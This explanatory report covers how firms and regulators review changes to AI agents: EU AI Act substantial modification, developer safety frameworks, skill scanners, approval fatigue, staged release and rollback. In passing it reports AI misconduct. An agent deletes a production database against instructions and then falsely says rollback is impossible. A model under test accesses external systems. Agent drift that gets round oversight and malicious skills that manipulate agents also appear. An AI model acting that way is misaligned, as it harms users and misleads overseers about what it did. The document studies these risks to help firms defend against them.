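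A plan that is sound for one component can also miss how changes to that component affect others. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Two others use that score, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and one to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

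The invoice firm could have the same problem if a new PDF library returned amounts in cents and the reconciliation script was written for euros. The library might read every invoice correctly and still cause wrong matches, so the tests in the plan should cover everything that uses the library's output.

### Substantial modification in EU law

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" legally makes the system a new one, so it needs another assessment.

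Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, set out the definition in Article 3(23). A change made after the system goes on the market or into use is substantial if the provider's initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose the provider assessed. In symbols,

$$S = \neg F \land (C \lor P)$$

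where *S* means that the change is substantial, *F* that the provider foresaw or planned it, *C* that it affects compliance and *P* that it modifies the purpose. Size doesn't appear in the formula. A huge upgrade that the provider assessed in advance isn't substantial, while a one-line edit that nobody foresaw can be.

The Act applies the same idea to systems that keep learning. According to Schnurr, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment, as long as they stay within the limits of the provider's risk assessment. This is similar to the FDA's plan. However, the FDA must authorise that plan, while under the Act the provider in many cases assesses its own system.

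Schnurr notes that under the European Commission's Blue Guide, an official but non-binding manual on product rules, a new assessment doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. A change of responsibility may be a greater burden than the assessment. If a company other than the original provider makes the substantial modification, that company becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A firm that bought a high-risk agent and added its own tools could therefore become responsible for the whole system.

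These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the Act because delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new deadlines:

- December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants.
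- August 2, 2028, for systems covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list an agent that reads invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payments, and find that it becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. If the firm started using its agent to judge individual people's creditworthiness, the change of purpose could make the firm the provider of a high-risk system.

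Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may be more relevant to a company that sells such agents. It covers standalone software, including agents that aren't high-risk, and defines substantial modification in almost the same way. Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance under which a company asks whether an update introduces new routes of attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Adding web browsing would meet that description, since it exposes an agent that holds private data to pages written by strangers.

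### Foreseen choices, learning and drift

It is harder to apply the EU test to an agent that changes as it works. Nannini and colleagues divide such changes into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Examples | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | Choosing a tool from a documented catalogue, learning from context within a session, retrieving documents | No, if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed it |
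| Continued learning | Updating the model's weights from deployment data, training on conversations with users | Possibly, if the initial assessment didn't cover it |
| Emergent drift | New patterns of tool use, memory that builds up across sessions, combining tools to go beyond the documented uses, getting round oversight | Hard to determine, because the provider may be unable to detect or describe it |

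When the invoice firm's agent chooses between the mailbox tool and the supplier look-up in its documented catalogue, it is doing what the firm approved. When someone adds a tool to the catalogue, the firm has to check whether it anticipated that tool in its assessment. Writing "the agent may use any public skill" in the documentation wouldn't be enough, because the provider must also have tested the behaviour and assessed its risks.

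The line between learning and drift is less clear. Nannini and colleagues treat memory that lasts between sessions as drift, but an owner can foresee that an agent with a notes file will write notes. If the firm documents which notes the agent may save, and tests the agent once it has accumulated several months of notes, the assessment has covered much of this change. It has not covered notes that nobody expected, such as an instruction to ignore small price differences.

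From this analysis, Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't meet the Act's requirements. The argument runs as follows:

1. A provider has to be able to show that its system still behaves within the limits it assessed.
2. If drift is untraceable, the provider can't tell when the system has left those limits.
3. So the provider can't show compliance with the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

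The second premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the first. The first is plausible, because an assessment would mean little if it covered only the system's first day. But "untraceable" is a matter of degree. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code showed that a small decline can easily escape testing. No provider will detect every small shift, so the conclusion is convincing only if regulators specify how large a shift a provider must be able to detect. Nannini and colleagues rely on Rath's simulations for evidence that drift is measurable.

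Nannini and colleagues also describe their conclusion as the current legal position, but they published in April, before the July amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 or later. Providers therefore have time to make drift traceable before the requirements apply.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save versions of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and permissions at set intervals. They also recommend monitoring the agent's behaviour against the assessed baseline, setting thresholds that trigger reassessment, and writing down how to decide whether a change meets the legal test. The law firm Bristows gives similar advice and points out that all three kinds of change may look identical from outside. If the invoice agent stops flagging a certain supplier, for example, the cause could be a different choice of tool, a newly trained model or an old note in its memory,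 and only a saved history would show which.

EU product law treats a modification as a single event. Under the Blue Guide, a software change results in a new product if it alters the original functions or performance in a way the risk assessment didn't anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues argue that this approach suits a software update better than an agent that changes a little every day, since nobody supplies the agent again after it changes.

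### CERRE's proposals

In a paper published in June by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, Schnurr is more concerned about making the test too strict. Frequent updates are a normal part of building AI systems, and Schnurr warns that a broad definition could discourage providers from improving them. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, although according to the paper its conclusions are the author's own.

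It nevertheless treats several changes to agents as possible triggers. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should distinguish the layers at which changes occur:

- **The model**, such as training it on different data.
- **The system around it**, such as external tools, agent scaffolding (the harness and related code) or revised prompts that unlock new capabilities.
- **Safeguards**, such as filters and safety thresholds.
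- **Organisation**, such as arrangements for human oversight.

A new tool or harness can therefore count even if the model stays the same. The edit to the approval list in (f) can also count, since it changes both a safeguard and the oversight arrangements. These are proposals for guidance, and a change at one of these layers would still have to meet the definition in Article 3(23).

It is unclear whether changing a system's settings triggers a new review. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If its staff start using the system for internal promotions, feed it attendance records and add video analysis, they have probably made a substantial modification. But they might only adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. This changes no code or training data, but the system may then treat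 people differently. Schnurr leaves this case open and asks for guidance. A vendor could settle it in advance by assessing a permitted range for each control.

Many small updates could undermine the test for a substantial modification, so Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether they add up to one. This would help with recorded changes but not much with the untraceable drift that worries Nannini and colleagues, because a reviewer can't add up changes that left no record. The two papers' proposals work best together if the provider saves versions as Nannini and colleagues recommend and reviews them at the intervals Schnurr suggests.

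A provider that sells a general-purpose agent, such as an assistant for any office task, may never have carried out a high-risk assessment, so there would be nothing to compare a change with. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider, but an agent might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr asks for guidance on who would be responsible in that case. Until that guidance exists, a firm can protect itself by writing down its agent's purpose and prohibited uses, even if the law doesn't require an assessment.

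### What prompts a new evaluation by AI developers

The companies that make the models have their own rules for re-evaluating them, but these concern the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it also publishes an analysis of a single model in two situations:

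- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Neither of these triggers mentions a new tool or harness. The nearest provision requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also keep track of noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in a risk report and generally report them in a later one.

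This could leave a gap of several months. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed that new code around an unchanged model can greatly improve its performance. Under Anthropic's wording, a similar improvement on a dangerous task might not trigger an immediate analysis of a publicly released model, although the next regular report could cover it. More frequent reports would shorten the gap but might be less thorough. Anthropic (2026) writes in its history of the policy that it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

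OpenAI also bases its rules on capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for "covered systems". A system with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One with Critical capability, which could open new routes, also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and can ask for further evaluation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. On this wording, a new harness would trigger a review if it took a system over a threshold, but adding a tool wouldn't trigger one by itself.

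eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI said in August that it was tightening network access and permissions in its research systems and preparing another version of the framework. Because the incident depended on what the model could access, it supports treating access, as well as capability, as a reason for review.

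Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind updated in April, similarly centers on the capability levels at which frontier models could pose severe risks. New tools would presumably matter if they raised a model to one of those levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

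The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also applies to the companies that make models. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under the code. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

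The invoice firm still has to make its own decision. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects, with separate duties. If the firm gives its agent a way to send email, it changes the agent. The model's developer won't normally know about the change and has no reason to run a new evaluation.

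### Classifying changes by their effect on the business

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a scheme that an ordinary firm could use directly. Its *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* classifies each change to an agent by technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is the kind of change, such as an update to a prompt, a tool, the model or the architecture. Business impact ranges from none, through a minor adjustment or a significant process change, to a change that affects compliance. The combination determines who must approve the change, how much to document and how thoroughly to test.

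Four levels on each side make 16 combinations. AWS describes only the extremes, so the firm has to decide how to review the rest. A change to a prompt's wording that has no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets a full review.

The second dimension is more useful for the invoice agent. The overdue-suppliers skill in (d) is only text, but it could be a significant process change because it affects which suppliers get paid first. The edit in (f) is even smaller, but it removes a financial control. A technical review alone might approve both, whereas under AWS's scheme someone from finance would also review them.

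The scheme doesn't specify who judges the impact, and the agent shouldn't judge its own changes. An agent that had just written a reconciliation script might sincerely say it has no business impact. The firm could have the harness assign a default level, so that anything involving payments counts as a significant process change until a person lowers the level.

AWS also recommends a periodic review, for example every quarter, to catch cases where an unchanged agent no longer fits the business because the business has changed. AWS warns against making the process too burdensome, because teams will then bypass it for urgent changes and leave no record.

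### Verdicts on the six changes

No regulator has ruled on an agent like this one, so comparing the three official tests requires assumptions. Suppose the firm offers its agent to federal agencies as a cloud service, and the invoices count as the agencies' data. Suppose a reviewer has approved the sample plan for file-reading libraries, and anything outside the plan needs a new review. Suppose also that the agent is high-risk under EU law, and that the firm assessed it when it had only its three original tools.

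Web browsing (e) is the most straightforward case. It closely matches FedRAMP's example of an AI capability that affects customers' data in a new way, it is outside the plan, and under EU law it is an unforeseen change that affects at least the agent's security. FedRAMP would require six weeks' notice and an assessment but not government approval, whereas under the plan a reviewer could refuse the change.

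The "send" function (b) raises the same concerns and also a timing problem, because the firm can't give 30 business days' notice of a change that the server's operator has already made. It can comply only if the harness blocks the new function until the notice period ends, which is another reason to tie approval to exact definitions.

Under FedRAMP's rules, the edit to the approval list (f) is better classed as transformative than as a routine configuration change, because it alters the risk profile of a service that pays people. Under EU law, it is one of the clearest cases for a new review, because it removes human oversight, which is a requirement for high-risk systems.

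The tests differ most on the script (c) and the skill (d). FedRAMP's categories mainly concern security, service and customers' data. The skill moves no data and needs no new security plan, so it would probably count as adaptive, and customers would hear about it up to 10 business days after the agent had begun paying suppliers in a different order. The script might even count as routine, if the firm had a mature process for checking such scripts. But both changes are outside the plan, so a reviewer would see them before they took effect.

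Whether the script or the skill counts as a substantial modification under EU rules depends on what the firm wrote in its original assessment. If the firm foresaw that the agent would save scripts for matching payments, and tested some, the script isn't a substantial modification. If the assessed purpose was to draft payments as they fell due, a skill for deciding which suppliers can be paid later may well change that purpose and so count as substantial.

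The firm should follow the plan for these two changes, because a notice sent afterward would come too late to stop a flawed script or a harmful skill. If the reviewer finds most matching scripts are harmless, the firm can add them to the plan, with tests, and stop reviewing each one.

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict based on an interpretation of a rule's general wording. The other verdicts follow from one of FedRAMP's own examples or from the text of the sample plan.

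| Change | FedRAMP | Change control plan | EU AI Act | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) PDF library | Adaptive when first installed*, routine for later patches | Covered, if it passes the tests | Not substantial, unless it weakens accuracy or security in a way nobody foresaw* | Yes, no new review |
| (b) New "send" function | Transformative, if it can reach outsiders | Outside the plan, new review | Substantial* | Partly: all treat it as serious, but FedRAMP requires notice and not approval |
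| (c) Self-written reconciliation script | Routine if a mature process checks such scripts, otherwise adaptive* | Outside the plan, new review | Depends on whether the assessment foresaw such scripts* | No |
| (d) Overdue-suppliers skill | Adaptive* | Outside the plan, new review | Substantial if it modifies the assessed purpose or affects compliance* | No |
| (e) Web browsing | Transformative | Outside the plan, new review | Substantial* | Partly, as for (b) |
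| (f) Edited approval list | Transformative* | Outside the plan, new review | Substantial, because it removes human oversight* | Partly, as for (b) |

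## How approval, testing and rollback work in practice

Suppose the firm has decided that the overdue-suppliers skill (d) needs a review, and a finance employee has requested one exact version of it and listed the payments it would affect. The firm reviews that version in several steps because no single check can find everything that might be wrong with it.

| Step | What it can catch or stop | What can get past it |
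|---|---|---|
| Restricting sources | Skills from unknown publishers | A trusted publisher's mistake or stolen account |
| Scanning | Familiar malware, code that sends data out | Bad advice in ordinary language |
| Testing in isolation | Wrong payments on past cases | Faults that appear only with live data |
| Approval by a person | A change that makes no business sense | Anything the person doesn't read or understand |
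| Limited release | Faults that appear in everyday work | Rare faults |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes in who gets paid, and when | Slow changes, and harm that looks like normal work |
| Rollback | Further harm from the new version | Harm already done outside the firm |

### Restricting sources

Anthropic says the owner of an organisation's Claude account can turn off user-created skills, leaving employees with only the skills the owner supplies and those built into Claude. A firm can also limit Claude Code to approved plugin marketplaces, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). TestingCatalog's *Anthropic upgrades Cowork and plugins on Claude for Enterprise* (2026) reported in February that administrators on the Enterprise plan can build private marketplaces.

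Employees can submit their own skills to the organisation's library, and the organisation can require a review first. According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, each new version then goes through the same review, and everyone using the skill stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the update. This comes close to tying each approval to the exact content reviewed.

A reviewer also must be able to read the skill. Novaknown reports that on Anthropic's cheaper Team plan, administrators can see the names of skills that employees create but not the files. The reviewer would have to ask the author for a copy and trust that it matched the one in use.

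Restricting sources reduces the number of people who could supply a harmful skill, but it doesn't check what the rest supply. If the overdue-suppliers skill comes from a respected accounting firm, it is unlikely to steal passwords, but its advice may still be wrong for the installing company's suppliers.

### What scanners catch

The simplest scanners read a skill's files without running them. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one that looks for risky commands, disguised data, unusual combinations of software libraries, ways a password could leave the machine, and code that does more than the skill's description suggests. They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, and made most of the malicious ones by inserting attacks into ordinary skills.

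The scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data, 42% of those that manipulated the agent through written instructions, and none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. Those 11 used ordinary delete commands, which look the same in a legitimate clean-up script. The reported precision implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 ordinary skills, or 4.8%. Some kinds of attack had only a few samples, so the detection rates for those kinds are rough.

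Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, ran a larger comparison, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub. They had a language model generate most of the malicious skills, ran each one in a sealed environment and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack. They then tested 12 scanner configurations, including these six:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms on popular skills |
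|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model read a skill's instructions and code together, so they catch more attacks. They also raise more false alarms, because many harmless skills need to run commands or ask for a login. Guo and colleagues assumed that the popular skills were harmless because they had passed ClawHub's screening, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

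Attacks written as instructions are harder to catch than attacks in code. The AI-Infra-Guard scanner caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. It caught 35.8% of attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, and Cisco's best scanner caught 32.1%. A skill that quietly favoured one supplier would be one such attack. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on malicious instructions, but in their detailed results Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of those skills.

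A scanner's score also depends heavily on which attacks it is tested against. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills in the collection that real attackers had published, about four times its overall rate. Most of those skills contained instructions to install a fake prerequisite containing malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703. A firm comparing scanners should ask which attacks a vendor's figure covers.

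Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills in two registries as malicious. At that rate, the chance that a warning from Sentry's scanner is correct is

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 0.984}{0.0016 \times 0.984 + 0.9984 \times 0.234} \approx 0.007$$

or about one in 150. A firm that installs ten skills a year can have someone investigate the two or three warnings it should expect. A marketplace with a million skills would get more than 200,000. A clean result is more informative, since only about one in 30,000 skills that passed would be malicious, provided that real attacks resemble those in the benchmark.

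### Scanning in Anthropic's products

Anthropic began scanning skills and plugins for its customers in August 2026, but Novaknown reported in November that only the Enterprise plan includes the scanning. That plan requires at least 20 seats, while a company with two people can use the marketplace on the Team plan. Microsoft scans and signs every extension in the marketplace for its code editor, VS Code, and removes blocked ones from users' machines.

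Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms that scanning is limited to Enterprise plans. Claude reviews each third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it, and rates it pass, warn or fail. A user can still use a skill rated warn after acknowledging the warning. A fail blocks the skill, but an owner or an authorised manager can allow that version. The next version gets a new scan.

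The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that employees create with Claude, or anything the organisation installed before turning scanning on. It also doesn't cover skills that developers upload through Anthropic's programming interface, for which Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends a review checklist and pinning. So the scan could cover the invoice agent's overdue-suppliers skill but not the new "send" function on the tool server.

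Anthropic warns that a skill with no malicious intent can pass and still behave in unintended ways. This is the main worry about the overdue-suppliers skill.

### Testing in isolation

The next step is to run a copy of the agent with the skill on past invoices, without access to real accounts. A robotics experiment shows how such a test can fit into a longer process. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who also measured how many sound robot updates a release test rejects, designed four checks for a new version of a robot's skill. Each has an equivalent for the invoice agent.

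| Check | Question about the new version | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the system still use it? | Does a new PDF library still return amounts in euros? |
| Policy | Do the existing rules cover everything it can do? | Does the approval list mention the new "send" function? |
| Behaviour | Do its errors, delays and retries stay within expected limits? | Does the agent with the new skill still draft payments correctly? |
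| Recovery | Can the system stop it and return to the old version? | Can staff remove the skill and cancel its pending payments? |

A new version goes through seven stages:

1. The system registers it without activating it.
2. The system applies the four checks.
3. The new version runs in isolation, with disturbances such as noise and delays.
4. It runs alongside the old version on live inputs, without controlling the robot.
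5. The system activates it if the results are good enough for that setting.
6. Monitoring looks for problems after activation.
7. If it finds any, the system restores the old version and records what happened.

Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They prepared 18 sound upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The checks at stage 2 blocked 18 of the faulty upgrades and none of the sound ones. The other six had faults too small to trigger the checks, but later stages caught them.

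The team then compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment with 15 different random seeds. An unsafe activation occurs when the system puts a new version into use and that version leads to unsafe behaviour.

| Policy | Task success, last round | Unsafe activations, last round | Rule violations, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Every upgrade, unchecked | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
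| Upgrades that pass the checks | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit is clear, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in unsafe activations (*p* = 0.003). But zero in 15 runs doesn't mean zero risk. If the true chance of an unsafe activation in the last round were 18%, 15 clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in 20, because

$$(1 - 0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05$$

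On average, unchecked upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points over no upgrades, while checked ones raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.094), but Qin and colleagues treat it as probably a real loss. They also say that the checks preserved most of the benefit of upgrading, which these averages don't support.

The results depend on the thresholds. Loosening them by 10% halved the share of faulty upgrades that the early checks blocked, from 75% to 37.5%. In another test, with three increasingly strict settings, the process stopped every faulty upgrade but seems to have rejected between 54% and 64% of sound ones. The paper labels this figure a false accept rate, but the explanation beside it describes rejections, and a process that stops every faulty upgrade can't also accept half of them.

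### What a robot arm leaves out

The experiment is good evidence that several imperfect checks can work together. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents, for several reasons.

Qin and colleagues planted the faults and designed most of them to violate one of the four checks. They acknowledge that faults from real training might be harder to find. The robot tests also involved no attackers, while an invoice agent faces people who design attacks to pass its checks.

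The robot's skills had fixed inputs and outputs, and the part that chose between skills never changed. The overdue-suppliers skill is text whose effect depends on the request, the agent's notes and the other skills the agent has loaded. Unlike the robot, the agent can also write a persuasive summary for the person who approves its upgrade.

Success was easy to measure because the arm either placed the object correctly or didn't. It is harder to measure for a skill that chooses which overdue supplier to pay first, because two experienced accountants might disagree about the choice. The firm has to decide what a good result is before it can test that skill.

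### Whether people read what they approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention.

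A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

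Combining the testers and the classifier would have helped very little. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have blocked 943 (89.6%) and missed 110. A firm that adds human approval to an automatic check may therefore gain almost no extra protection, even though its records will show two approvals.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no data or money of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a finance employee releasing real payments. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The rate could well differ at the invoice firm, but a control that misses six in seven dangerous commands needs more than a small fix.

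Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the figure doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans. Still, the firm would do better to ask someone in finance one substantial question about the overdue-suppliers skill than to ask for approval each time the agent opens it. The reviewer should see the skill's text and the payments it changed in testing, such as one to a small supplier who would now wait three weeks longer.

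The classifier can take over reviewing routine commands, but it makes mistakes. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the synthetic examples Apollo Research used to attack it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a change to how the firm pays its suppliers is one.

### Approval boards and failure rates

DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams build and release software, has found little support for sending every change to a committee, as a firm might do in response to careless approvals. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about how often their teams released software, how long a change took to go live, how long they took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure.

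DORA sorted the teams into four levels of performance. Teams at the lowest level typically reported that 46–60% of their changes caused a failure, compared with 0–15% at the other three levels. Teams that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager tended to deliver software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

The proposed explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. The 2019 report, in a passage quoted by Redgate, links extra approvals to larger, less frequent releases, which are likely to fail more often. If something breaks in a release of 40 changes, the team also has more places to look for the cause.

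This correlation comes from people's reports about their own teams, and it doesn't show that boards cause failures. A company with a fragile system may set up a board because its changes keep failing. DORA lists adding approvals after failures as a common mistake, and that habit would produce the same pattern even if boards did no harm. Company size may also matter. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA thinks heavy processes and tangled systems are both likely reasons.

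The survey also defined a failure as a change that degraded the service and needed repair, so it would not count it as a success if a board stopped an employee from redirecting payments. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that boards prevent ordinary breakdowns, but it is little evidence of whether they prevent fraud or leaks.

The problem of large batches probably applies even more strongly to agents, because an agent can propose changes much faster than people can read them. If it proposes *λ* changes a day and reviewers handle *μ*, the backlog after *t* days is

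$$(\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

If agents propose 30 changes a day and reviewers check 20, 200 changes would be waiting after 20 working days. Reviewers would then be tempted to approve them all at once, which is the sort of large release that DORA warns about.

As an alternative, DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. This works when the author is a person who produces a few changes a day and can explain them. It is harder to apply to agents, because an agent could produce more changes than its colleagues can review, and a second copy of the same model isn't an independent reviewer.

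The firm can still use part of DORA's advice. DORA warns against treating all changes equally, so the firm could use automated tests for routine changes, such as a new version of a file-reading library, and have people review those that affect money. DORA also notes that a board far removed from a change may not understand it, so an employee who deals with the overdue suppliers every week is a better reviewer of the overdue-suppliers skill than a committee of IT managers. The harness can also limit the agent to a few proposals a week, so that the agent has to propose its most useful changes first and the reviewer can keep up.

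### Limited release and monitoring

Once someone has approved the skill, the firm can try it on live work before relying on it. The safest way is a shadow deployment, in which the firm runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same incoming invoices but sends staff only the payments drafted by the old version.

In the robot experiment, 40% of the regressions the team found before activation showed up only when the new version ran alongside the old one. Isolated testing missed every case in which the new version kept retrying a task, because that fault appeared only with live timing. This comparison used five random seeds.

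For the invoice agent, a month of shadow running would include new suppliers and unusual emails that aren't in the firm's test cases. The shadow copy reads the real mailbox, so it must have no way to send messages. This means the firm can't learn how suppliers would have replied to the new version's messages.

The firm could then let the new version draft real payments for a small group of suppliers. Such a trial finds common faults quickly but can easily miss rare ones. If the skill mishandles one payment in 200, the chance that a trial of 50 payments contains no mistakes is

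$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

or 78%. The firm would need about 600 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so a small supplier base might take years to reveal it.

Monitoring has to cover what the trial misses. The firm could set alerts for payments to new bank accounts, a supplier who suddenly waits much longer for payment, or a rise in the number of payments that staff correct by hand. Qin and colleagues estimated that without monitoring after activation, the share of unsafe activations in their system would rise from zero to 10.4%. They recalculated this figure from recorded runs rather than repeating the whole experiment, so it is only a rough guide.

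An alert works only if someone has chosen the right signal to monitor. If the skill gradually shifted the firm's early payments towards one supplier, each payment could look normal and trigger no alert. A monthly comparison with the payments the old version would have drafted could reveal the shift, but only after the firm had made the payments.

### What rollback can undo

If the skill turns out to be harmful, the firm can return to the approved version of the agent. Qin and colleagues tested rollback 240 times by disturbing the simulated robot after an upgrade, for example with noisy sensors or delayed movements. The system returned to safe operation in 79.6% of attempts, according to the detailed results (79.8% in the abstract).

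Rollback failed about one time in five, even though the simulator could restore the robot's position instantly. The team's list of possible causes includes damaged data, incompatible components and triggering the rollback too late. An upgrade can also remove something that rollback needs. In one of the team's examples, a new version of the grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips a check of the arm's alignment. Every action stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on that check. The team estimated that without the recovery check before activation, rollback would succeed only 58.3% of the time.

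Removing the overdue-suppliers skill from the invoice agent takes seconds, but that may not restore the agent's old behaviour. While using the skill, the agent may have saved notes, scheduled jobs and put payments in the queue. The firm needs a copy of the agent's memory from before the installation and a list of everything the agent has scheduled since. The firm should also practise the rollback on a test copy before an emergency.

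Rollback works on systems the firm controls. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, which was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. A firm should therefore check its backups itself rather than rely on the agent's report of what can be recovered.

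Restoring the old version of an agent doesn't reverse its payments, because the money is already in someone else's account. The firm can ask the recipient or the bank to return it, but an honest supplier may take weeks and a fraudster will already have moved it. If the agent releases 20 payments an hour and staff notice a fault after six hours, rollback prevents further payments, but the firm still has to try to recover the 120 already sent.

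A leak is harder still to reverse. If the agent emails the supplier list to a stranger, the stranger has a copy that the firm can't delete by changing its own systems. The firm can disable a leaked password, but it has no similar remedy for leaked supplier names or the prices it pays.

Controls on such actions therefore have to apply before the agent acts. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by how serious and how reversible they are. An agent can read files or edit a private copy without asking. It needs approval for the exact action before it sends an email or puts a program into live use, and deleting data should need two people or a special emergency procedure.

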